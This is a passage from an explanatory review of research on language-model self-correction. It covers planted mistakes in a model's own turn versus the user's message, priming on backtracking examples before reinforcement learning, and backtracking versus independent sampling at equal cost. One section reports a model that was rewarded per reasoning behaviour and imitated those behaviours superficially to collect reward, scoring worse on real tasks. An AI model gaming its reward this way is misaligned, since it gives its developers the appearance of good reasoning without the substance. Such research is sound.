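- PRM800K-SC has 448 mathematics problems with faulty solutions that language models actually produced.

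Tsui tested 14 open models that were not trained as reasoning models, or that had their reasoning mode switched off. The score is the share of problems on which a model still reaches the right answer, and the "blind spot" compares the two placements:

```
Blind spot = 1 − (accuracy, mistake in the model's own turn)
                 / (accuracy, mistake in the user's message)
```

If a model reaches the right answer 80% of the time when the mistake is in the user's message and 28.4% of the time when the mistake is in its own turn, its blind spot is 1 − 28.4/80, or 64.5%. Tsui reports the same average for the 14 models.

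A model can have a large blind spot and still be bad at correcting users. On PRM800K-SC, Llama-3.1-8B recovered from 18.1% of the mistakes in user messages and 2.0% of those in its own turn, which gives a blind spot of 89%. Models also varied widely around the average. On the trivial questions, two Qwen3 models recovered from 0.4% of the mistakes in their own turn, while Llama 4 Scout recovered from 97.6%.

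Some of the gap may come from whether the last message calls for a reply, rather than from who made the mistake. A model would normally stop after a complete answer such as "The answer is 3.", whereas a user's message always calls for a response. This could explain why Claude Sonnet 4, which Tsui tested separately, did worse on trivial questions (42.7% correct) than on word problems (65.5%) when the mistake was in its own turn. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate the effect of the speaker's role from that of the turn's position.

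### "Wait" and the training data

Tsui then added a single word after the mistake in the model's own turn. The table shows average accuracy across the 14 models.

| | SCLI5 | GSM8K-SC | PRM800K-SC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistake in the model's turn | 49.9% | 18.3% | 20.0% |
| The same, followed by "However" | 89.7% | 60.2% | 43.8% |
| The same, followed by "But" | 92.2% | 61.1% | 43.0% |
| The same, followed by "Wait" | 95.7% | 79.6% | 50.4% |
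| Mistake in the user's message | 91.0% | 88.1% | 62.0% |

Adding "Wait" reduced the average blind spot by 89.3%, to about 7%, so the models had the knowledge to correct many of these mistakes. But every solution in the benchmark contains a mistake, so the scores don't measure how often "Wait" would make a model abandon correct working. That happened often when d'Aliberti and Ribeiro told small models to reconsider.

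Tsui attributes the blind spot to the examples used to train chat models, which are mostly polished answers. In five common collections of these examples, the median example had no correction words, such as "wait", "but" or "however", and 95% of the examples had at most one. In two collections of reasoning traces, which are much longer, the median numbers of correction words were 30 and 170. A third collection, s1K-1.1, had a median of zero, although developers have used it to train reasoning models.

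To test the explanation, Tsui fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 short reasoning traces, over 98% of them on subjects other than mathematics. The blind spot fell by 76.0%. On the word problems, accuracy with the mistake in the model's own turn rose from 1.9% to 36.3%, but accuracy with the mistake in the user's message fell from 65.2% to 55.6%, which also makes the blind spot smaller. If the latter had stayed at 65.2%, the remaining blind spot on these problems would have been 44% instead of 35%, so most of the improvement came from the higher accuracy on mistakes in the model's own turn.

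### Does it matter who seems to have made the mistake?

Tsui also looked for the effect of the speaker's role inside two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. The planted mistake is identical in both placements, so a consistent difference in the models' internal activations should reflect whose turn it is in. Tsui measured the activations at the last token of each of N mistakes and averaged the difference:

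d = (1/N) × Σ (activation in the model's turn − activation in the user's message)

Tsui calls d the conversational-role direction. Steering the model by subtracting d while it processes a mistake in its own turn shifts its activations towards those for a user's mistake. On the word problems, this raised Llama's accuracy from 1.9% to as much as 31.4%, while a random direction of the same size left it below 3%. Accuracy was 65.2% when the mistake was in the user's message, so steering closed at most a little under half of the gap. "Wait" barely moved the activations along this direction, which suggests that the word works in some other way.

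Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, tested whether a model is more likely to reject a wrong claim from its own thoughts when the claim also appears under another role, such as a user's message. They used nine models in 12 combinations of model and task. They planted a wrong claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, in a model's thoughts, kept 30 tasks per combination on which the model had failed to correct it, and then asked the model to audit its reasoning. In other conditions, they also repeated the claim word for word as a user's message, a tool's output or a stored memory. In ten of the 12 combinations, the most effective of these roles raised the rate of explicit rejection by 23 to 93 points. Repetition alone does not explain this, because a second copy in the model's own thoughts raised the rate by only 6.7 points.

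Yet the final answers barely changed. Models often worked out the right answer without mentioning the wrong claim. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) calls this bypassing a planted step, rather than correcting it or carrying it through to the answer. Tsui's accuracy score counts bypassing as a success, while the rejection rate counts it as a failure, so the two studies measure different things. But both find that conventional models respond differently to the same words in a different role. One practical use is to have a model review its work in a fresh session, as *Cross-Context Review* (2026) proposes, though that paper did not measure the blind spot directly.

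Reasoning models relied less on the change of role to reject the claim. When the claim stayed in its own thoughts, gpt-oss-20b rejected it in 76.7% of the arithmetic tasks, compared with 16.7% for Qwen2.5-72B and 0% for Llama-3.3-70B. DeepSeek-R1 rejected it every time in a smaller test.

### A proposed mathematical explanation

Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, treat a mistake as a small disturbance to a model's internal state, and ask whether it grows or fades as the model writes. If h_t is the state at step t, the effect of a disturbance over T steps is

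```
J_t = ∂h_t / ∂h_(t−1)        (effect of one step on the next)
F   = J_1 × J_2 × … × J_T    (effect over all T steps)
```

The spectral radius of F, written ρ, is the size of its largest eigenvalue. If ρ is below 1, any disturbance dies away as F is applied repeatedly. Petrova and Vejsiu argue that a blind spot exists exactly when ρ is 1 or more, because the mistake then never fades and keeps affecting what the model writes.

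They make four assumptions:

1. No single step amplifies a disturbance by more than a fixed amount.
2. Each state equals the previous one plus an update.
3. F has only one largest eigenvalue.
4. Reinforcement learning changes the model by a limited amount at a time, which matters only for a separate result about training.

The second assumption is the weakest, because in a transformer, the kind of network behind these models, such a running sum passes from layer to layer at a single token, not from one token to the next. It is also unclear why, under this theory, the planted mistake in Tsui's experiment should count as an internal disturbance in one placement and as plain input in the other, since it is ordinary text in both.

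Their account of "Wait" has a further problem. They measure the strength of a correction word by κ, the relative size of the change it makes to the state, and say that it works if

κ > (1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ)

Under the theory, the blind spot occurs when ρ is 1 or more. In that range the right-hand side is zero or negative, so almost any word would work, and Petrova and Vejsiu concede that the threshold is "vacuous". Their example of the effect of "Wait" uses ρ = 0.95, where their theory predicts no blind spot to remove.

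Their data do not support the theory. They report an average blind spot of 64.5% for four models, but the individual figures (64.2%, 61.5%, 9.8% and 7.4%) average 35.7%. The 64.5% matches Tsui's average for a different set of 14 models. The training data and the speaker's role remain better-supported explanations.

### Unhelpful thoughts in reasoning models

Tsui found little or no blind spot in most reasoning models. For example, R1-Distill-Llama-70B, a Llama model fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's output, solved 91.6% of the word problems when the mistake was in its own turn and 88.9% when it was in the user's message. But Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) found in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* that models of this type recover badly from other planted text.

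They used 2,064 questions in mathematics, science and programming. One gives the values of a degree-5 polynomial p at the whole numbers from 2 to 7 and asks for p(8), which is 3/56. They paired each question with up to four kinds of unhelpful thought:

- An uninformative thought rambles about working step by step and never mentions the problem.
- An irrelevant thought solves an unrelated question, for example about photosynthesis.
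- A misdirecting thought solves a slightly different question, such as p(6) for a polynomial of degree 3.
- An incorrect thought tackles the right question but reaches a wrong answer, such as 1/9.

Yang and colleagues first asked five R1-Distill models, with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters, to judge whether each thought was helpful. The larger models recognised irrelevant thoughts almost perfectly, but all five did badly on incorrect ones. The researchers then put the same thoughts at the start of the models' own traces and let the models continue. Accuracy fell for every kind of thought, and in the worst case one model lost 92% of its original accuracy.

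The second test is harder because the model had to find the fault unprompted, whereas the instructions in the first test specified what kind of fault to look for. The difference between the two tests shows that a model may fail to use an ability it has, much as in Tsui's experiment.

Larger models were no better at recovering from short irrelevant thoughts. When Yang and colleagues planted only the first tenth of one, the smallest model was 1.3 times as accurate as the largest. Two other model families showed a similar tendency. The researchers read 30 failures by the 70-billion-parameter model and found that in 28 it continued the irrelevant thought. All but one of the 30 contained at least one "aha moment", but the model was only rechecking details of the wrong problem.

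Adding "But wait, let me think again" raised accuracy by 15 to 34 points after incorrect and full-length misdirecting thoughts, but only to about half its normal level at most. This result is much weaker than Tsui's, though the material was also harder to recover from. The incorrect thoughts were entire failed solutions by a 1.5-billion-parameter model, so they could contain several mistakes and usually ended with an answer. The questions were also harder because the researchers left out every one that the small model had solved five times out of five.

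### One wrong step in a correct trace

von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, criticise this set-up as closer to an attack on the model than to ordinary reasoning, because none of the trace is the model's own. They took correct traces by nine open-weight reasoning models and cut them at five points, from 10% to 90% of the way through. At each cut they planted a wrong step, a false fact, the opening of an unrelated trace or one of four milder changes. The same model then continued eight times, and they counted it as robust if at least five of the endings were right.

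By this measure, the models nearly always recovered. The smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, did worst, and early changes did more damage than late ones. QwQ-32B and EXAONE-Deep-32B stayed above 99% accuracy even after five planted wrong steps, separated by the models' own reasoning. In one mathematics problem, the researchers inserted a false rule about multiplying two-digit numbers by 9. R1-Distill-Qwen-14B responded "Wait, no, that's not quite right" and returned to the equation in the question.

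This looks like the opposite of what Yang and colleagues found, although the two studies share several models. One likely reason is that the planted text followed correct work on the right problem, so the model could return to that work. The problems were also easier, since the researchers kept only those that all nine models had solved.

Some of the planted "mistakes" may have been correct. In one problem, putting a 5 in front of a two-digit number gives 12 less than nine times the number. (The number is 64, because 564 = 9 × 64 − 12.) The paper's example of a wrong step restates this condition correctly. The researchers had another language model write these steps, and if it often failed to make them wrong, the measured recovery rate would be too high.

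On logic problems, adding "Wait" raised robustness by about one point or less after a wrong step or a false fact, but by 7 to 21 points after an unrelated opening. The models already expressed doubt without being prompted, in about 15% of sentences in unaltered traces. That share jumped after an intervention and returned to normal within about five sentences.

Recovery depended mainly on which model continued the trace. The 1.5-billion-parameter model recovered on 65.3% of problems when it continued its own traces and on 67.1% when it continued traces from QwQ-32B. QwQ-32B recovered on 97.1% when it continued the smaller model's traces.

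### Planted against natural mistakes

A planted error may be unlike anything the model would write. A capable model almost never writes that 1 + 1 is 3, so an error like that may be easy to catch. An obvious blunder in the model's own turn may also be a situation that its training never covered. The model's natural mistakes usually look plausible to it. If a mistake comes from misunderstanding the problem, the same misunderstanding is likely to affect any later check.

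Tsui tested natural mistakes by collecting wrong answers that three small models had given and left uncorrected, then showing them to the same models as if the user had written them. The models reached the right answer in only 4.3% to 10.8% of cases. The blind-spot formula isn't informative here because the collection includes only mistakes the models had failed to correct in their own turn, so their accuracy in that condition is necessarily zero.

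Llama-3.1-8B recovered from 65.2% of the planted mistakes in users' word problems, but from only 9.9% of its own mistakes on one collection of mathematics problems. These natural mistakes come from harder questions, though leaving out the olympiad-level problems raises the figure only to 12.4%. Attributing the mistake to someone else therefore did not lead to a right answer for roughly nine in ten natural mistakes. Tsui accordingly presents the 64.5% as a property of the controlled design, not as an estimate of how often models fail in use.

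*Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (Phan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) found a similar contrast in reasoning models. The researchers planted an arithmetic slip, such as 3 + 4 = 6, in traces by three R1-Distill models and Qwen3-4B. On school word problems, the R1-Distill models corrected the slip within the trace less than 6% of the time. But in 55% to 78% of cases they gave the right final answer after the trace had ended on a wrong one. In one example, the trace ended on $20 and the final answer was $18. Qwen3-4B corrected the slip within the trace far more often, in 42.7% of the word problems and 81.9% of a harder set.

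Silent recovery was rare when the faulty trace was the model's own. Phan and colleagues give rates of at most 1.9%, but they divide by all traces, most of which were correct. Among traces that ended on a wrong answer, the recovery rate on the word problems was about 5% to 11%. This is still far below the rate for planted slips, but the comparison again doesn't separate the effect of the type of mistake from that of the question's difficulty. A fairer comparison would use questions that a model usually gets right and plant one of its own occasional wrong attempts.

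These rates cover only mistakes still present at the end of the trace. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) includes repairs made along the way, and its figures are higher. On Math500, reasoning models recovered from 40.8% of the failures detected in their work and conventional models from 17.8%. On LogiQA2, a set of logic questions, the conventional models recovered more often than the reasoning models.

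Stronger models can correct a smaller share of their own mistakes than weaker ones. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 and a Claude model corrected their own mistakes at 1.6 to 1.7 times the rate of a stronger DeepSeek model. Its "error depth hypothesis" is that stronger models avoid shallow slips, so their remaining mistakes are harder to fix. If so, planted slips would be a poor guide to how strong models handle their own mistakes.

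A model's internal activations may indicate that a reasoning trace is wrong even when the text does not. Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, trained a simple classifier on these activations to predict whether a trace was correct. Given one correct and one wrong trace, it would rank the correct one higher 95% of the time, compared with 59% for a classifier that saw only the text. The models rated their confidence at 4.55 out of 5 for wrong traces and 4.87 for correct ones. The activation classifier already reached 79% after the first step, before most mistakes could have happened, so it may partly be detecting hard questions. The researchers also tried to use the signal to correct the mistakes, but failed.

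## Teaching backtracking before reinforcement learning: the Countdown experiment

Tsui's chat model corrected more planted mistakes after fine-tuning on traces that contained corrections. Gandhi and colleagues tested whether such examples also affect how much a model gains from reinforcement learning. In the number game Countdown, a small Llama model improved far more if it had first trained on 1,000 examples that included backtracking, even when every example ended in a wrong answer.

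### The game

In Countdown, a player combines given numbers by addition, subtraction, multiplication and division to reach a target, using each number no more than once. One example asks for 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4. A first attempt might go like this:

```
30 − 25 = 5
5 × 4 = 20
20 + 3 = 23     (too low)
```

The player can then go back to the 5 and add the 3 before multiplying:

```
5 + 3 = 8
8 × 4 = 32
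```

The solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Some versions let the player leave numbers out, so 25 + 3 + 4 also works in those. The game requires search but little mathematical knowledge, and a program can check any answer.

### Same training, different gains

Gandhi and colleagues trained two base models of about 3 billion parameters, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, with reinforcement learning for 250 steps each. At each step, the model wrote four responses to each of 256 problems. A correct answer earned 1 point, and the right format earned 0.1. The training algorithm, PPO, compares each response's reward with a second network's prediction, whereas DeepSeek's method compares it with the rewards of other attempts at the same question.

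Both models started with similarly low scores. Around step 30, Qwen's responses became much longer and its accuracy began to climb. Qwen finished at about 60% and Llama at about 30%.

To look for the cause, the researchers used GPT-4o-mini to count four behaviours in the models' traces. The examples below show how each might appear in the puzzle above.

| Behaviour | Definition | Possible example |
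|---|---|---|
| Verification | Systematically checking a result | "This gives 23, not 32." |
| Backtracking | Explicitly revising an approach after detecting an error | "That won't work, so back to 5." |
| Subgoal setting | Breaking the problem into manageable steps | "First, make 8." |
| Backward chaining | Working back from the target | "32 is 8 × 4, so 25, 30 and 3 have to make 8." |

The categories overlap, since the last example also sets a subgoal. The paper reports no comparison between GPT-4o-mini's counts and human labels.

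Before reinforcement learning, Qwen showed all four behaviours much more often than the small Llama model. It also showed them more often than Llama-3.1-70B, which is more than 20 times its size but still backtracked little. The paper gives these frequencies only in a chart. During training, Qwen verified and backtracked more as its accuracy rose, while the small Llama model did little of either throughout.

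These counts are less reliable later in training, when Qwen stopped putting its checks into words. GPT-4o-mini's instructions illustrated verification with explicit remarks, such as "This sequence results in 1, which is not equal to 22", so it would probably have missed unstated checks.

The starting frequency plausibly matters because reinforcement learning can reward backtracking only when the model does it. With 1,024 responses per step, a model that backtracks in one response per thousand produces about one example per step, and that example earns the main reward only if its answer is right. A model that backtracks in 30% of responses produces about 300. But Qwen and Llama also differ in their training data and design, so comparing them can't show that the behaviours caused the difference.

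### Priming Llama with examples

Gandhi and colleagues therefore changed the behaviours directly. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet solve 1,200 Countdown problems using only specified behaviours. Before reinforcement learning, they fine-tuned each model on 1,000 of the solutions, which they call priming. One set of examples contained only backtracking, three combined it with one other behaviour, and a fifth contained all four behaviours.

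Two control sets tested whether longer responses alone would help. One left the reasoning empty, and the other filled it with placeholder tokens to match the length of the examples with all four behaviours. Another set contained all four behaviours but only wrong answers.

| Examples used to prime Llama | Result after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|
| None | About 30% |
| Empty reasoning | About 30–35% |
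| Filler of matching length | About 30–35% |
| Backtracking, alone or with other behaviours | Large gains, matching or exceeding unprimed Qwen |
| All four behaviours, wrong answers only | The same as with correct answers |

Reinforcement learning then led models primed with all four behaviours to backtrack and verify more, but to set fewer subgoals and do less backward chaining. Subgoal setting and backward chaining each persisted when the priming examples had paired that behaviour with backtracking alone.

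All five behavioural sets included backtracking, so the experiment doesn't show whether verification or backward chaining would have been enough without it. The controls show that extra tokens don't produce the gain, but not whether relevant working without backtracking would. Filler might teach a model not to reason, since Qwen stopped exploring the four behaviours after priming with empty reasoning.

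A plausible explanation for the result with wrong answers is that a failed Countdown attempt can still contain correct arithmetic and sensible changes of direction. The model learns moves to try from these examples, and reinforcement learning later rewards the attempts that succeed.

### A test with mathematical web text

The priming examples were all Countdown problems, so they might have taught Llama about the game as well as the behaviours. Gandhi and colleagues therefore ran another test with OpenWebMath, a collection of mathematical web pages. They first used Qwen-2.5-32B to look for the four behaviours in 200,000 documents from this and a similar collection, and found that backtracking and verification were infrequent.

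The researchers then built two training sets of 8.3 million tokens each, one from documents that showed the behaviours and one from documents that mostly lacked them. They used Qwen-2.5-32B to rewrite both sets as questions, thoughts and answers. After training on the first set, Llama gained about as much from reinforcement learning on Countdown as Qwen had, but after training on the second it improved only a little.

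According to the main text, the rewriting preserved the presence or absence of the behaviours in the original documents. But in the appendix, the instructions for the first set explicitly require the behaviours. Some of the backtracking may therefore have come from the rewriting model, so the test is weaker evidence that developers could get the same result just by filtering existing text.

### What the gains do and don't show

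Together, the two interventions are good evidence that, in this setting, a model's behaviours before reinforcement learning affect how much it gains. They do not show that each backtrack repairs an error. A model could abandon a promising line and still succeed later because it tries many combinations. In Countdown, a program could check this by computing whether the target was still reachable from each abandoned position. In the example above, 20 and 3 cannot make 32, so going back was right. Gandhi and colleagues counted backtracks but did not report how many were justified by this test.

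### How many backtracks help?

*How Much Backtracking is Enough?* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is the closest follow-up and fills the gap left by the filler controls. The researchers used a solver program to write Countdown examples with an exact number of backtracks. Examples with no backtracks went straight to the solution, and each backtrack added a wrong branch and a return to the last valid step. The problems had four to six numbers. The table shows percent accuracy after fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

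| Backtracks per example | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 38.9 | 38.6 | 37.6 |
| 1 | 69.7 | 59.4 | 63.0 |
| 2 | 60.8 | 57.7 | 48.2 |
| 3 | 32.4 | 31.4 | 44.4 |

One backtrack was also best for a newer model, Qwen3.5-2B, which scored 47.6% with one and 35.2% with none.

Without priming, Qwen2.5-3B reached 47.9%, so it did worse with examples of perfect solutions than with no examples. After training on those examples, it wrote only 109 tokens on average, which suggests that it had learned to answer without searching. The version primed with one backtrack wrote 796 tokens, several times the length of the example that Cai and colleagues print, so it had presumably learned to backtrack repeatedly. Part of its advantage may come from this extra computation. *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (2025) tested the alternative of using extra computation for independent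 attempts.

The benefit of backtracking depends on the task. On Arc-1D, where the model has to infer the rule that transforms a row of coloured cells, all three models did best with no backtracks. On 9×9 Sudoku, Qwen2.5-3B scored 14.4% with no backtracks and 28.9% with five, but 0% with one or ten. The other two models did better with any number of backtracks than with none. Cai and colleagues conclude that harder tasks need more backtracks, but their evidence comes from only three tasks, and the two zero scores suggest that the Sudoku training was unstable.

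Models still learned from examples that were incorrect attempts at the right problem, but when the researchers shuffled the examples so that each problem was paired with the working for another, reinforcement learning achieved almost nothing. One of the resulting models wrote "Wait, this doesn't lead to the correct solution", went back two steps and stated that 933 matched the target, but then submitted an expression equal to −1,377.

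Behaviours other than these four may also be useful. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment with the same Qwen and Llama models. The models improved faster when primed on traces written like a conversation between several viewpoints than when primed on monologues, particularly early in reinforcement learning.

### Larger models and other tasks

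The effect is much smaller in the best test with a large model. In *ASTRO*, Kim, Goyal and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-70B on mathematics. They used a search program to explore many possible solutions to each problem, then turned the search paths into about 36,000 written examples, most of which included dead ends and backtracking. They trained a control model on the same number of direct solutions from the same searches, then gave both models equally long reinforcement learning.

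| | Original model | Primed with direct solutions | Primed with backtracking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math500 | 65.8% | 79.8% | 81.8% |
| AMC 2023 | 37.5% | 60.5% | 64.4% |
| AIME 2024 | 10.0% | 27.1% | 30.0% |

Backtracking examples added two to four points. The control achieved at least 85% of the total gain on each exam without them. The two-point difference on Math500 is ten problems and could be due to chance, though the model trained on backtracking examples scored higher on all three exams. The researchers also report that versions of the model saved during training scored higher when they backtracked more, with correlations of 0.82 to 0.85. But backtracking and accuracy both rose as training went on, so they would be correlated even if neither affected the other.

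A much smaller model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, gained somewhat more. When Cai and colleagues primed it on step-by-step solutions to competition problems, its final score was 20.8%. The score was 25.7% when a stronger model had first rewritten the solutions to include one mistake and its correction. The rewriting may also have changed the style of the solutions, which could explain some of the difference.

Jin, Paladugu and Xiong (2025), in *Beneficial Reasoning Behaviors in Agentic Search and Effective Post-training to Obtain Them*, tried priming on models that search the web to answer questions. They used examples from Gemini 2.5 Flash that showed all four of the behaviours they wanted: checking information across sources, judging which sources are reliable, adapting the search and recovering from mistakes. After reinforcement learning, Qwen3-1.7B averaged 22.3% on three benchmarks with this priming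 and 13.9% without it. Priming with randomly chosen Gemini examples raised the score to 18.4%, so more than half of the gain did not depend on selecting for the behaviours, though many of the random examples also showed some of them.

As in Countdown, whether the answers in the examples were correct made almost no difference. In a separate comparison, models primed on wrong answers finished at 23.5%, and models primed on right answers finished at 23.6%.

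Jin and colleagues also tried rewarding the behaviours directly, adding 0.1 to the reward for each one that appeared. The share of traces with error recovery rose from 39.7% to 86.5%. But on GAIA, a test of general assistant tasks, the model scored 7.8%, compared with 16.3% when it was rewarded for correct answers alone. The researchers suggest that it had learned to imitate the behaviours superficially to collect the reward.

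### Learning to backtrack without examples

Priming isn't always necessary. In *SimpleRL-Zoo*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train ten base models on mathematics problems, without fine-tuning them first. They used GPT-4o to label the behaviours in the models' answers to olympiad problems. In Mistral-Small-24B, verification and backtracking rose from almost none to about 50% of responses, while its average score on mathematics tests rose from 27.6% to 49.6%. Verification also became three to four times as common in Llama-3.1-8B, a larger relative of the model that had made little progress on Countdown. A model that rarely shows these behaviours at first can therefore still acquire them, though perhaps more slowly.

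Training on examples of backtracking also does not guarantee that a model will backtrack. In *Project Aletheia*, Dixit, Liang and Telang (2026) fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-7B for one pass over 496 logic solutions that contained conflicts and corrections, without reinforcement learning. The model explicitly backtracked on only two of 40 test problems, and a control trained on the same solutions with the corrections removed never did.

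A model can also improve without reflecting more often. In Zeng and colleagues' experiment, Qwen-2.5-7B often showed reflective behaviours at the start of training, and their frequency barely changed. Its average score still rose from 40.3% to 55.2%.

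## One long search or many short attempts: backtracking at equal computing cost

Cai and colleagues found that backtracking makes a model's responses longer on Countdown. A model could instead use that extra computation for several short, independent attempts without backtracking. Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues compared the two approaches in *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*, giving each the same amount of computation. Independent attempts worked better on Countdown, but not on hard Sudoku, where backtracking did.

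### Two kinds of training

The researchers trained very small models from scratch, with 17 million parameters for Countdown and 38 million for Sudoku. For each game, one model learned from full records of a depth-first search and another from correct solutions only.

Depth-first search makes one choice after another until it reaches a solution or a dead end. At a dead end, it returns to the most recent choice that still has an untried option. One of the Countdown puzzles asks for 16 from 96, 11, 78 and 22, using every number. The search runs as follows, with deeper choices indented further:

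```
96 − 78 = 18            leaves 11, 22, 18
    22 − 11 = 11        leaves 18, 11
        18 − 11 = 7     not 16
        18 + 11 = 29    not 16
    18 − 11 = 7         leaves 22, 7
        22 − 7 = 15     not 16
        22 + 7 = 29     not 16
    22 ÷ 11 = 2         leaves 18, 2
        18 − 2 = 16     solved
```

The backtracking model trained on records like this one. For the direct model, the researchers kept only the three steps that lead to 16.

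The Countdown search skipped branches that looked unpromising to save time, and it solved 57% of the 500,000 training puzzles. The backtracking model trained on the failed searches as well as the successful ones. The Sudoku grids started with about 20 of their 81 cells filled. The Sudoku search used seven standard solving techniques, guessed when it got stuck, and solved 98% of the puzzles.

In the tests, the backtracking model wrote one trace of up to 4,096 tokens. The direct model used best-of-n sampling with a perfect checker. It made n separate attempts, with some randomness so they differed, and a puzzle counted as solved if any attempt was right.

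### Matching the cost

Counting tokens would make a long trace look cheaper than it is. A model relates each new token to all the earlier ones in the same response, so every token costs a little more than the one before. Qin and colleagues therefore matched the two methods by arithmetic operations:

```
Operations = N × L × (c × T + d × T(T + 1)/2)
```

N is the number of responses, T the number of tokens in each, L the number of layers in the network and d the width of each layer. The constant c covers the work per token that doesn't depend on length. For the Countdown models, L is 8, d is 512 and c is about 2.2 million.

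By this formula, one trace of 4,096 tokens takes about 107 billion operations. If a direct attempt takes 256 tokens, the same number of operations is enough for about 23 attempts, compared with 16 if we matched by tokens.

### Opposite results

On Countdown, the direct model did better at every budget. With the full 4,096 tokens, the backtracking model solved 102 of the 200 test puzzles (51%). The paper shows the direct model's accuracy only in a chart, but describes it as comparable to that of a later model that solved nearly 70%. The direct model improved steadily with each doubling of its budget, while the backtracking model gained less and less.

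On Sudoku, the backtracking model did better at every budget, though its lead shrank as the budget grew. These accuracies also appear only in charts.

A model that perfectly imitated the search it was trained on would solve about 57% of Countdown puzzles and 98% of Sudokus, so the Countdown backtracking model was already close to its limit. Consistent with this, in tests with models of 3 million to 144 million parameters, larger backtracking models did better on Sudoku but not on Countdown, where larger direct models did improve. Some of the contrast between the games may therefore reflect the quality of the search records rather than the value of backtracking.

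### A poor search order and too many words

Qin and colleagues propose two reasons why backtracking did badly on Countdown. The first is that the backtracking model had learned a poor search order. On the puzzles it solved, it tended to reach many wrong results before the right one when the depth-first search had also done so. The direct model solved most of its puzzles within ten attempts, including many that had taken the search far longer. However, these counts don't measure how much computing each model used, because a wrong result may take one line of a trace, while a failed attempt is a complete response.

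To test this explanation, they trained another model on a mixture of 32 search strategies. Some were depth-first and others breadth-first (exploring several options at one level before going deeper). This model beat the original backtracking model but not the direct one. It was nearly as accurate as the searches it had learned from, so better examples might have improved it further.

The second proposed reason is verbosity. The search records spell out every step, including ones the model might work out without writing them down. The researchers trained another model on records that left out one intermediate step. It solved 124 of the 200 puzzles, compared with 102 for the original. The paper says the new model solved every puzzle the original did and more, but its table shows that the new model solved 41 puzzles the original missed and failed on 19 the original solved. The net gain is still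 unlikely to be due to chance. According to the researchers' summary, the direct model kept an edge over both variants, especially at larger budgets.

### Why depth matters

A Countdown puzzle with four numbers takes three operations, whereas a hard Sudoku leaves about 60 cells to fill. Qin and colleagues suspected that backtracking helps when a solution involves many successive choices, and changed both games to test this.

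The researchers made Countdown deeper by joining two puzzles. The player had to combine four numbers to make a fifth, then use it with three others to reach the final target. The direct model's lead shrank, and at some computing budgets the backtracking model overtook it. The researchers also made Sudoku shallower by filling in ten more cells. With 38 million parameters, the backtracking model's lead shrank at every budget, but with 17 million the results were unclear.

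The joined puzzles show why depth could matter. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of solving each half. A complete attempt then succeeds 4% of the time, so independent sampling needs an average of 25 attempts, or 50 tries at a half. A model that can keep a solved first half needs an average of five tries at each half, or ten in all.

*Let Me Think!* (2025) also reports that one long chain used computation far more efficiently than many short ones on graph connectivity, the task of determining whether links join points in a network. Once the chain was long enough, though, extra attempts became the better use of computation.

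### After reinforcement learning

Qin and colleagues then trained both Countdown models further with the reinforcement learning method that DeepSeek used for R1-Zero. The backtracking model's success rate rose from 51% to nearly 70% with 4,096 tokens, well above the 57% achieved by the depth-first search it had learned from. It also no longer failed on the same puzzles as that search, which suggests that it had found a better search order. The training reused puzzles the model had already seen, so the gain did not come from new material.

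Reinforcement learning made the direct model much better at solving a puzzle in one attempt. It solved 82 of the 200 puzzles, or 41%, although the paper also gives the figure as 42.5%. But its attempts had become more alike, so making more of them helped less than before. The original direct model could solve all 82 of those puzzles within 64 attempts, so the training had mainly made solutions it could already find more likely.

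Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?*, traced a similar loss of variety to unexplained choices in the training solutions. They fine-tuned small models on problems with two chains of equations, only one of which led to the variable in question. The training solutions started down the right chain without explaining why. As training continued, single attempts improved, but the chance that at least one of many attempts was right eventually fell. When each training solution began with the reason for its choice, the chance of at least one right answer in 32 attempts reached 100% and stayed there.

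### Can anyone recognise the right attempt?

Best-of-n sampling requires a way to pick out a correct attempt. Qin and colleagues treated this step as using no computation, which is reasonable for Countdown and Sudoku because a short program can check an answer. They acknowledge that many tasks have no such check.

Suppose a model makes ten independent attempts at a problem, each with a 20% chance of success. All ten fail with probability 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, so at least one succeeds about 89% of the time. But someone who can't tell right answers from wrong ones and picks at random will still be right only 20% of the time.

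Most real checkers fall between these extremes. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula for a system that picks at random among the answers its checker accepts, and gives no answer if it accepts none:

```
s = t × p + f × (1 − p)
P(right answer submitted) = (t × p / s) × (1 − (1 − s)ⁿ)
```

Here p is the chance that an attempt is right, t is the share of right answers that the checker accepts, and f is the share of wrong answers it accepts. The table shows the formula's results when p is 20%.

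| Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Success with 1 attempt | Success with 10 attempts | Limit with unlimited attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 20% | 89% | 100% |
| 90% | 10% | 18% | 66% | 69% |
| 90% | 50% | 18% | 31% | 31% |
| 100% | 100% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

A checker that accepts 10% of wrong attempts limits success to 69%, because wrong attempts are four times as common as right ones.

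Extra attempts also help less than the simple calculation suggests because problems differ in difficulty. Iyengar reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved competition problems from the MATH dataset 27% of the time on average. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts would include a right answer for 96% of them. The actual figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

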